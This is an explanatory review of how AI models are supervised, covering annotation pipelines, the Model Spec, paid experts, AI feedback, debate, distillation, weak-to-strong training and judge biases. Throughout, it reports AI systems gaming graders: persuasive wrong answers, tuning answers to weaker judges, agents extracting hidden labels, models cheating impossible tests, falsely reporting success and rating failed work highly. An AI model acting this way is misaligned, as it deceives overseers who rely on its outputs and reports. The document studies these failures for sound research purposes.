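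More capable learners could make the problem better or worse. In the opening example, suppose that persuasive wrong answers win approval 60% of the time. A learner that is right half the time wins approval for 55% of its honest attempts, so training favours persuasion. If it becomes right 80% of the time, that figure rises to 76% and training favours honest attempts. But a more capable learner may also write more persuasive wrong answers, and people will give it harder tasks. The outcome depends on whether evaluators' ability to check the work keeps up with the difficulty of the tasks they assign.

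A model's behaviour may also depend on how it expects its work to be graded. In experiments with DeepSeek v4 Pro, *why do models task game* found that the model's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability influenced whether it took shortcuts. A test with a strong, visible grader may therefore underestimate how often the same model takes shortcuts elsewhere.

Results from models deliberately trained to deceive do not necessarily carry over to models that learn to mislead by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. An earlier version had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had trained to write them on a secret cue, but the method did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model, which had learned to mislead by accident.

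### Time, later outcomes and better information

More time should help evaluators who can check the work but are in a hurry. An adult reading at about 240 words a minute would need about 15 minutes to read one of Wen and colleagues' passages, but their judges had three minutes. The benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers can evidently answer the questions. However, those people answered the questions themselves, without a model arguing for the wrong answer.

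In this experiment, the reward model for arguments had learned from people with no time limit, yet the model trained on it misled readers about as much as the one trained on Chatbot Arena. The extra time may still have been useful, because a reward model can miss distinctions that careful people make. But designers can't assume that giving evaluators more time solves the problem.

Waiting for the outcome before collecting feedback would help with mistakes that eventually become obvious. A traveller who rates a booking assistant straight after the conversation may praise it for a ticket that doesn't exist, but would rate it much lower at the airport. The delay has to be long enough for the harm to appear. In another of Williams and colleagues' tasks, simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did had a pleasant experience at first, which raised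 their later ratings, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Feedback given one message later rewarded bad advice because the harm would take years to appear.

Long delays also remove much of the advantage of learning in a loop. Cursor can update Composer so often because users react to its edits almost immediately. If the company waited six months to see whether an edit caused problems, Composer would have gone through several versions, and other programmers would have changed the code. Some harms would never reach the person who gave the rating. Delayed outcomes are probably more useful as a check on quick ratings than as a replacement for them.

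The most direct remedy is to give the evaluator better information. White lines showed whether the robot was holding its object, and a booking assistant's users could see the result of each booking directly from the airline. The information must come from a source the learner can't alter and be short enough to read. Otherwise users may get long logs, as in Lang and colleagues' second example, or a complete record in which the one important line is easy to miss. Other models can help people find that line, but they also make mistakes.

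Developers should measure quality separately from approval. They can take a random sample of outputs, have experts check them slowly or compare them with known outcomes, and keep the results out of the reward. In the example where approval rose from 70.5% to 91.5% while correctness stayed at 70%, checking 200 answers would estimate correctness to within about six points, which is precise enough to reveal the gap. The check works only if the experts can recognise the persuasive mistakes. For questions that nobody can yet answer reliably, neither a larger sample nor a higher approval rate would show whether the answers are correct.

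## Which people supervise, and who instructs them

An expert with enough time can find out whether a program works, but checking can't settle whether a chatbot should raise ethical objections when someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. People disagree about that, so somebody has to decide, usually someone other than the person labelling the answer.

### From a written standard to a label

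OpenAI answers the tobacco question in its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In an example reproduced in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the model should go straight to the plan, and first asking the user to consider whether the business is ethical violates the Spec. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Spec. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and staff from a range of departments approve the final updates.

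A standard like this can pass through several hands on its way to a training label:

1. Employees write the standard.
2. Researchers turn it into guidelines for annotators, with examples and rules for difficult cases.
3. A data vendor recruits the annotators. Its managers answer questions about the guidelines, and its reviewers check the work.
4. An annotator judges a particular answer.
5. Software combines several annotators' judgements or keeps a single one, and may discard those that fail a quality check.

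An annotator who disapproves of smoking may prefer the answer that begins with ethics, but guidelines that follow the Spec would require them to choose the other one. If they don't, a reviewer may send the work back, or a filter may drop their vote. OpenAI's staff would therefore have decided the disputed question at the first step, leaving the annotator to decide only smaller ones, such as which of two plans is more realistic.

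It is harder to establish how closely real guidelines follow the Spec. In 2024 OpenAI said it intended to use the Spec as guidelines for researchers and trainers working on RLHF. But the Spec leaves out most details of training, so outsiders can't trace a particular label back to it. Managers may also shift the emphasis when they instruct raters. *I Work in Hollywood* describes a job grading chatbot replies to people's personal problems from 1 to 5, with a justification for each grade. Questions about the task went to a daily video meeting, and a recent graduate ran the project.

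In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the change was made because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec is still the only source of "root-level" instructions, which neither developers nor users can override.

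Most of the rules are defaults that people can change. If a user asks the model to insult them for fun, it should generally do so, despite a default against abuse. An annotator therefore has to read the user's request before deciding whether an insult is a fault.

The five values can conflict, as care for the user and faithfulness to the request do when someone asks for help sending an angry email they may later regret. Under the new Spec, the model may mention the likely regret but must not treat its own prediction as the user's decision, so this question is settled before an annotator sees any emails. Mowshowitz complains, however, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. Someone later in the process then has to decide those cases, possibly without realising that they are setting policy.

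### InstructGPT's contractors

The instructions that OpenAI published with InstructGPT in 2022 are unusually specific about conflicts between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, contractors had to rank a truthful and harmless answer above a more helpful one unless the other answer was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. While collecting training data, however, OpenAI had told contractors to put helpfulness first. The researchers set these priorities, and the contractors judged whether one answer was "much" more helpful than another.

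OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35 and 89% had a university degree. The most common nationalities among them were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, and 17% were American. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but to save money OpenAI had most comparisons labelled only once, so most labels were one person's choice rather than a combination of several people's.

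Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the model had only learned these contractors' tastes. They hired others who had produced no training data, and this second group preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate. This suggests the result did not depend on individual quirks, but it is weaker evidence about the wider public, because the second group came from the same vendors and worked for the same company. The researchers wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of the contractors, of the customers whose prompts they used, and of themselves, since they wrote the instructions, and they did not claim to have aligned it to human values in general.

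### The move to paid experts

Forty educated freelancers could tell which of two chatbot answers read better, but finding the flaw in a financial forecast takes someone who knows finance. AI companies now pay for that knowledge on a large scale. The journalist Josh Dzieza, reporting for The Verge and New York Magazine, interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. His investigation appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). According to the article, training on people's ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still unreliable. Programming was an exception because software can check whether code runs. Companies set out to create similar tests for other fields by paying professionals to write *rubrics*, detailed lists of what a good answer must contain.

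On a typical project, one expert writes a request and a rubric, and another writes an ideal answer. Others grade the model's answers against the rubric, or grade the rubric itself. Some clients want only "stumpers", requests that the current model fails. On larger projects, teams of lawyers or consultants spend days inventing a company, including its emails, meeting minutes and forecasts, so that another team can look for tasks in it that the model fails.

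An expert who writes a rubric has more influence than one who compares two answers, because the rubric can be used to grade many answers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens writing rubrics to designing the bar exam. A lawyer whose rubric gives points for warning the client about every risk, and none for brevity, is making a value judgement as well as a legal one.

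Mercor, one of the largest vendors, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States, according to Fortune (2026). Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). On December 4, 2026, median advertised rates for US residents in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, according to the job board AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. Advertised rates may differ from what people earn, and jobs in the same category may demand very different skills.

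At those prices, an hour with the most expensive expert costs as much as twelve and a half hours with the cheapest. The cheaper hours are probably better value for matters of taste, because they can cover more people. The expensive hour is better value for catching a subtle legal mistake that most of the cheaper workers would miss. Google's experiment with unsafe ads supports paying for skill on hard cases, since experts agreed with one another much more than crowd workers agreed with the experts.

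Employees and ordinary users also supervise models, and each group has different strengths.

| Supervisors | What they can judge well | Cost and incentives | Whom they represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Everyday tasks with clear instructions | Cheap; they gain by working fast and passing checks | People who use crowd-work platforms |
| Contracted specialists | Work in their own field | Up to hundreds of dollars an hour; they must satisfy a reviewer within a time limit | Educated professionals, at Mercor mostly in the US |
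| Employees | Whether an output meets the company's standard | Salaries; they have a stake in the company's success | One company's staff |
| Ordinary users | Whether an answer suits their own needs | Free; they want to finish their own task | Users who choose to react |

### Time limits, monitoring and chatbots

High hourly pay doesn't guarantee careful work. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed about Mercor said that projects demanded more as they went on, allowed less time and paid less. One writer moved to a project that also required stumping the model, had the same time limit and paid $8 an hour less. Projects also stopped without warning. When new tasks appeared, hundreds of people rushed to claim them before they ran out.

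Software called Insightful recorded what workers did on their computers and could label some of their time unproductive. One television writer, who feared being removed for working too slowly, switched it off while reading the instructions and worked unpaid whenever a task ran over the time limit. If others did the same, the recorded times were too short, and managers who relied on them would have set limits that left no time to read the instructions.

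Workers often did not know which company they were working for or what the data was for, and contracts forbade them to discuss it. This makes it harder for them to decide cases the guidelines don't cover. For example, an annotator deciding whether a reply's tone is appropriate would judge differently if they knew the product was for children.

Vendors say monitoring is necessary to count hours accurately and prevent cheating, and some contractors describe the pay as excellent. The interviews show a clear incentive to hurry, but not how common the problems are, and nobody interviewed measured whether the labels got worse.

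Data workers can also have an incentive to use AI, which all the data companies forbid because they are selling human expertise. One retail specialist had to write requests that a model would fail to answer. After the time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, 凤凰网 reports, she turned off the monitoring and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then had another chatbot make the result look more human.

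Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West measured this habit among crowd workers in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They had 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarise the abstracts of medical papers, then used keystroke records and a classifier trained to spot synthetic text to detect AI use. They estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), the estimate was about 30%. Asking people not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another, while those from people asked not to use AI contained fewer of the important keywords.

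Those figures are old, and they concern writing, where a chatbot saves a lot of effort. Choosing between two short answers takes one click, so people have less reason to cheat. Filling in a long rubric is closer in effort to writing the summaries. If a third of annotators pass on the same chatbot's verdict, they will form a majority on 21% of five-person panels, and the majority verdict on those panels will be the chatbot's.

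### Users as supervisors

Ordinary users know better than any contractor whether an answer met their needs, and collecting their reactions costs little. But their approval misled OpenAI with GPT-4o. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the new Spec, the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. A user who gives a thumbs-up to flattery is therefore rewarding something the company has ruled out, and the company has to decide whether to follow the user's rating or its own rule.

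Giving feedback can also change how users see the system. In the first experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, 107 crowd workers reviewed three rounds of 30 images from a simulated face detector. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also deleted or redrew the boxes around faces. The researchers told some participants that the detector was learning from their feedback, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The detector never changed and was right 80% of the time in every round.

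Participants nevertheless thought the detector was less accurate in the third round than in the first. Those who had corrected the boxes viewed its change more negatively, perhaps because spending time on each error made it more memorable. Telling participants that the detector was learning made no significant difference. The paper's abstract reports that giving feedback lowered trust, but trust ratings in this experiment did not differ significantly between the groups. An earlier version of the study provides clearer evidence of lower trust.

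Two further experiments used a more subjective task, in which a program sorted textbook passages into computer science and history and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. Some participants could change the highlighting. Giving this feedback had no measurable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. This time, participants in every group thought the program was improving, though its accuracy was again constant. Users' impressions of whether a product is improving can therefore be wrong in either direction, which makes them a poor test of whether their feedback is working.

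Giving users control can still benefit them, even if their corrections teach the model very little. The same paper cites research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect system if they could correct it.

### Whose opinions models reflect

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Models without feedback training came closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models had shifted towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. People over 65 were among the groups whose views the models represented poorly.

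Models absorbing their supervisors' views would explain the shift towards educated people, since most of InstructGPT's surveyed contractors had degrees. But the study compared finished models, which also differed in their training data and in the instructions their annotators followed. It shows that training changed whose opinions the models resembled, but not how much of that change came from the annotators.

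For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recorded who gave each judgement. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, surveyed them about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot, and had them hold 8,011 live conversations with 21 models. Participants chose their own topics and scored the answers. Different groups tended to raise different subjects and rank the models differently, so the choice of participants could affect which model ranked best. The sample is still far from representative of the world's population, because most of the conversations were in English and the participants were people who do online studies.

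Where annotators come from could change which answer wins. Suppose 60% of Americans and 30% of people elsewhere prefer answer A to answer B. In a pool of annotators that is 80% American, like Mercor's recruits, A wins with 54% of the votes. If only 20% of the product's users are American, just 36% of users would prefer A. Designers can correct for this by weighting the votes, but only if they recorded where each annotator came from and recruited enough people outside the United States.

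### Asking the public

A company can ask a cross-section of people to write the standard for a chatbot's answers instead of labelling the answers themselves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 trial of this by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's, to contribute 1,127 statements on how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned statements with broad support into a list of principles. This list overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

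They then trained one model on each list, using a model to apply the principles. The two trained models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social group, such as age and disability. The experiment can't show that bias was lower because the principles came from the public, since a company could have written principles that emphasized impartiality just as strongly.

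The procedure was least helpful on the most disputed questions. Participants disagreed about whether a chatbot should put the common good ahead of individual rights, so statements on either side were left off the list. Leaving them out is fair to both groups, but when a user asks about compulsory vaccination, some other part of the model's training will determine its answer. The researchers also decided whom to invite, which statements to remove as off-topic and how to merge similar ones.

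OpenAI has more clearly kept the final decision for itself. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about its models' behaviour, found that they mostly agreed with its Model Spec, and changed some passages where they disagreed. Constantin reports that OpenAI asked the public again with the October 2026 version, this time about where they disagree with the balance that version strikes.

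### Who should decide

Rahwan (2017) argued in *Society-in-the-Loop* that putting an expert in the loop solves only part of the problem. A pilot supervising an autopilot serves a goal that everyone on board shares. An algorithm that controls millions of driverless cars has to trade passengers' safety against pedestrians', and no operator has the standing to settle that trade-off for everyone. Rahwan defines society-in-the-loop as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. Society first has to agree on how to balance competing values and how to share the benefits and burdens. It then needs ways to check that the system follows the agreement.

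A strong objection to leaving all supervision to users is that a system can harm people who don't use it. Passengers buy self-driving cars and rate the rides, but pedestrians, who can also be hurt, have no such influence. Similarly, a chatbot's users can be happy with a persuasive fake review that harms the people who read it. Experts in law or medicine can estimate the harm, but they can't determine from that expertise alone how much of it is acceptable.

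The main argument for a company setting its own standard is clarity. OpenAI argues that a model won't learn which trade-offs to make just by becoming more intelligent, and that a published rule gives people something definite to criticise. It also worries that training a model to obey only instructions that OpenAI considers good for society would leave the company making very broad moral judgments. Letting users change most defaults reduces that power but doesn't remove it, because OpenAI decides which rules are defaults.

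Public authority also has practical difficulties, several of which Rahwan acknowledged. Lawyers and ethicists often can't state their expectations in a form that engineers can implement, and engineers can't always describe a system's behaviour in a form that others can check. A large sample may also be unrepresentative. Rahwan and colleagues collected over 30 million decisions about driverless-car dilemmas through a public website, but only from people who chose to visit it.

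It seems reasonable to give each group authority over the questions it is best placed to answer: experts over whether a contract is sound, users over how long the answers they receive should be, and some wider public process over harms to other people. The public process is the least developed of these. In Rahwan's comparison, citizens stay out of the details of government but can replace the people in charge. Neither the people who answer OpenAI's surveys nor the contractors who apply its guidelines can do that.

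## When other models take over the supervision

A company that has written down its standards can give them to a model instead of a contractor. Models already supervise several of the loops described earlier. Larger models label the situations that smaller ones reach, and a classifier checks Claude Code's commands. In *TILDE* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026), a teacher model took over whenever a robot's progress stalled. People in these arrangements mostly choose principles, teachers and tests instead of judging each output.

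### A model that judges from written principles

In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), a model makes the comparisons that people make in RLHF. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, turned to it partly because of a fault in Anthropic's human labels. Crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so an earlier model learned to dodge controversial questions. The researchers wanted a model that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. They replaced the human labels for harm with about ten written principles:

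1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful reply, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model criticises its answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it. It repeats this several times with principles drawn at random.
3. A second model trains to imitate the final rewrites.
4. This second model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle.
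5. A reward model trains on these choices, mixed with people's choices about helpfulness, and the rest proceeds as in RLHF.

People still write the principles and label helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. However, the workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so some of the improvement may come from a clearer standard rather than from using a model to judge harm.

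Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained one version of a small language model on people's comparisons and another on those of a much larger model, then had people judge the results. The two versions won equally often on summaries. In helpful conversation the AI-trained version won 52% of the time, which could be chance. In a harmlessness test, evaluators rated 88% of its replies harmless, compared with 76% for the version trained on human labels and 64% before either training. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

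The larger model chose the same summary as people 78% of the time, while earlier work had found that people agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. This comparison favors the model, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where people had expressed a confident preference. Smaller models agreed with people less often, and the smallest did so only 62.7% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, accepts that AI labels can match human ones on summaries and conversation, but warns that a biased judge can distort the learner's goal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens when the judge is weaker than the learner. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve hard mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its answers. The learner soon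 overtook the judge. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted.

### A model that helps someone else judge

Designers can also leave the verdict to a person and have a model write a critique to help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in model-written code. The models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, so the person still has to decide which criticisms are right.

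In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer, right or wrong. Debate beat consultancy in early experiments, where the debaters could read a long passage that the judge could not. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, so it probably came partly from debaters quoting evidence the judge hadn't seen.

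Two newer experiments tested people on subjects where many began with mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing each side. The table shows people's accuracy before and after they read the arguments.

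| Subject | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Science and technology | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

A single adviser can make people's judgments less accurate. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the adviser disagreed with them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites evidence that stronger advisers make judges less accurate, because judges agree with them more often.

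Debate did better, but the gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment is less impressive than it looks. Each question had two possible answers, so a judge who ignored their first opinion and guessed at random would have improved from 41.3% to 50%, which is just over half of the gain.

Results for model judges are mixed. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion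 instead of checking it. This suggests that a critic is more likely to help when it can assess solutions better than the judge can, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so one may be enough.

Kenton and colleagues went further and trained one model as both solver and critic, with the critic earning whatever reward the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy reached 74.7% and held up as training continued. But in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, although it may also have cut explanations that the judge needed.

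Help from a model can also make people's judgements more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't show which group was more accurate, but if the critique missed a serious flaw, all its readers would probably miss it too.

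The form of the help matters too. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people chose which law a piece of online content broke, sometimes with an AI assistant that was wrong. One group had a conventional assistant that explained its answer, and the other had an "evaluative" assistant, a kind that usually sets out evidence for and against the options. When the AI was wrong, the second group's odds of choosing correctly were about 11 times those of the first. That would raise a 20% chance of being right to 73%.

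### A stronger model that teaches a weaker one

A teacher model can supply better actions as well as judge the learner's. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, had a 72-billion-parameter model teach one with 7 billion parameters to solve problems by reasoning and running code:

1. The student first imitates a small set of the teacher's solutions, then attempts new tasks alone.
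2. If it fails, the teacher finds its earliest mistake and replaces only that step.
3. The student continues from there, and the teacher corrects any later mistakes in the same way, up to a limit of five attempts.
4. If the student completes the task, the corrected attempt joins the training data.
5. Reinforcement learning then restarts the student just before its original mistake and rewards it mainly for completing the task.

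The student performed nearly as well as its teacher across 12 benchmarks. People choose the teacher, the tasks and the definition of success. The definition is especially important because it is also used to check the teacher's corrections.

Some mistakes don't make a task fail, so they can pass from teacher to student unnoticed. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) planted such a mistake to test when students would pick it up. It trained teachers to end about 20% of eight-item lists one item early, which the students almost never did at first. The students then learned by on-policy distillation, in which they wrote their own lists and the teacher graded every token.

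The result depended on the training objective. *Forward KL* moves the student towards what the teacher would have chosen at each point. *Reverse KL* makes the student's own choices more or less likely, depending on the probability the teacher assigns them. After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 percentage points.

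If the student makes the mistake with probability p and the teacher with probability q, the push towards the mistake is roughly proportional to

- Forward KL: 2(q − p)
- Reverse KL: 2p(1 − p)(logit q − logit p), where logit x = log(x/(1 − x))

With q at 0.2 and p at 0.0007, these come to about 0.4 and 0.008. Reverse KL has little effect because it works through the student's own choices, and the student rarely makes this one. If p were 0.02, its push would be about 12 times as strong. Li, Jiang and colleagues caution that the formula doesn't predict how fast students learn the mistake.

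Reverse KL can delay an error without preventing it. When the researchers extended training to 210 steps, the student picked up the error in three of eight runs. Students that already made the error in as few as 0.1–0.3% of their outputs picked it up within 42 steps.

Many tests check only a model's most probable output, which can also hide the problem. If a student ends a list early 20% of the time, continuing is still its most probable choice, so it can get a nearly perfect score. Testing several randomly sampled outputs would reveal the mistake.

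### A weaker model that supervises a stronger one

People may eventually have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. To study this problem with current models, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which the research group EleutherAI writes as

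PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small supervisor's score, "student" is the large model's score after training on the supervisor's labels, and "ceiling" is its score after training on correct answers. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

Kenton and colleagues used the same measure for debate, with ordinary AI feedback as the lower score and training on known answers, which reached 77.30%, as the ceiling:

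(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

The 45% represents a gain of only about two percentage points, so PGR is easier to interpret alongside the original scores.

In Burns and colleagues' experiments on language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between that supervisor and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. The students probably did better than their supervisors because they already had much of the relevant knowledge from earlier training. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

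On the task closest to RLHF, predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the usual figure was only about 10%. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during a single pass through the data, as it began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the peak would help, but finding it requires correct answers that a real supervisor wouldn't have.

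*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this in theory and attributes the main limits to the supervisor's quality and to excessive training on its labels. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) adds that the method can fail when the strong model is confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots.

The low figure for preferences now looks less like a fixed limit. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a similar problem to nine research agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system,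 it gained only 0.5 points, which could be noise. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so 0.97 may partly reflect tuning to the test.

### A test that replaces judgement

Designers don't need a judge when software can check the answer. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the learner writes a solution, and software compares the final answer with a reference answer or runs the learner's program on a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. People choose the problems, supply the answers or tests, and decide what counts as passing.

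Rewarding a model based on a check of its final answer produced the highest accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, but the gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was larger than with a model judge. It also gives full reward to a correct answer with faulty reasoning.

Learners can exploit both judges and automatic tests. In experiments by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, some agents changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden correct labels. On the coding task, agents were supposed to learn from the weak supervisor but ran the programs themselves to find out which ones worked. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

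*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These tasks left no honest way to succeed, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary work. They do show what can happen when test writers mistakenly set a task that nobody can complete.

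### Biases and shared blind spots

Elasky and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found that strong model judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time. But the judges made systematic errors, favouring answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own writing. The position effect is the easiest to reduce. To do so, Lee and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A judge's preference for its own style is harder to remove, and a learner trained on that judge's scores may learn to write like the judge without getting better at the task.

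A model may also miss the same mistakes when judging work as when writing it. In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026), models that rated their own work gave mostly 4s and 5s, even when the work had failed.

Adding a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 labelled chatbot conversations and, with the best procedure, disagreed on only 6% of cases. This shows that they applied the guidelines consistently. But models can share an error, as those labelling TikTok comments did.

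### What agreement with people can't show

Developers often validate a model judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels, but this fails if the labels are wrong. If 80% of the labels are correct, a perfect judge will agree with only 80% of them, while a judge that reproduces every label, including the mistakes, will agree with 100%.

Judges with the same agreement rate can also differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose a judge agrees with those labels on 80% of yes-or-no questions. The judge is always right if the labels are wrong wherever it disagrees with them, but right only 60% of the time if the labels are right in all those cases. Anthropic's crowd workers, for example, rewarded evasive replies, so a judge that agreed with them perfectly would have done so too.

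Developers need to check a model acting as a judge against evidence that doesn't depend on its opinions. They can test the judge on tasks with known answers, as Kenton and colleagues did with mathematics, and repeat the test during training in case the learner has adapted to the judge. They can also use outcomes to select corrections, as Lyu and colleagues did when they kept only those that led to a completed task. But a model that judges mathematics well may judge legal advice badly, and a task can succeed despite a bad correction.

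Researchers can test model judges and the people who check them by planting errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a model judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained deliberate mistakes. The experts caught 44% of the mistakes and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

If experts with these rates audit a random sample of a judge's verdicts and 10% of the verdicts are wrong, they will object to 13.4% of the sample (0.1 × 44% + 0.9 × 10%). If none are wrong, they will still object to 10%. An auditor who knows both rates can correct for them, but would need about 2,500 reviews to estimate the true error rate with a standard error of two percentage points, compared with 225 for a perfect reviewer. The correction also assumes that real mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

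### Writing standards and auditing samples

One argument for moving people out of routine judging is that it makes the supervision clearer. Bai and colleagues point out that people can read ten principles and object to one, but can't grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. Developers can also change a principle without collecting new labels. Doing less routine judging also gives people more time for the cases where their judgement adds most.

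*RLTHF* (2025) offers some support. It combined AI labels with human labels on selected examples, using only 6–7% as many human labels as a fully human-labelled set. The resulting models did better than both models trained on the fully human-labelled set and models trained with the same number of human labels on randomly chosen examples. But another model judged these results, so they depend on the kind of supervision that the audits are meant to check.

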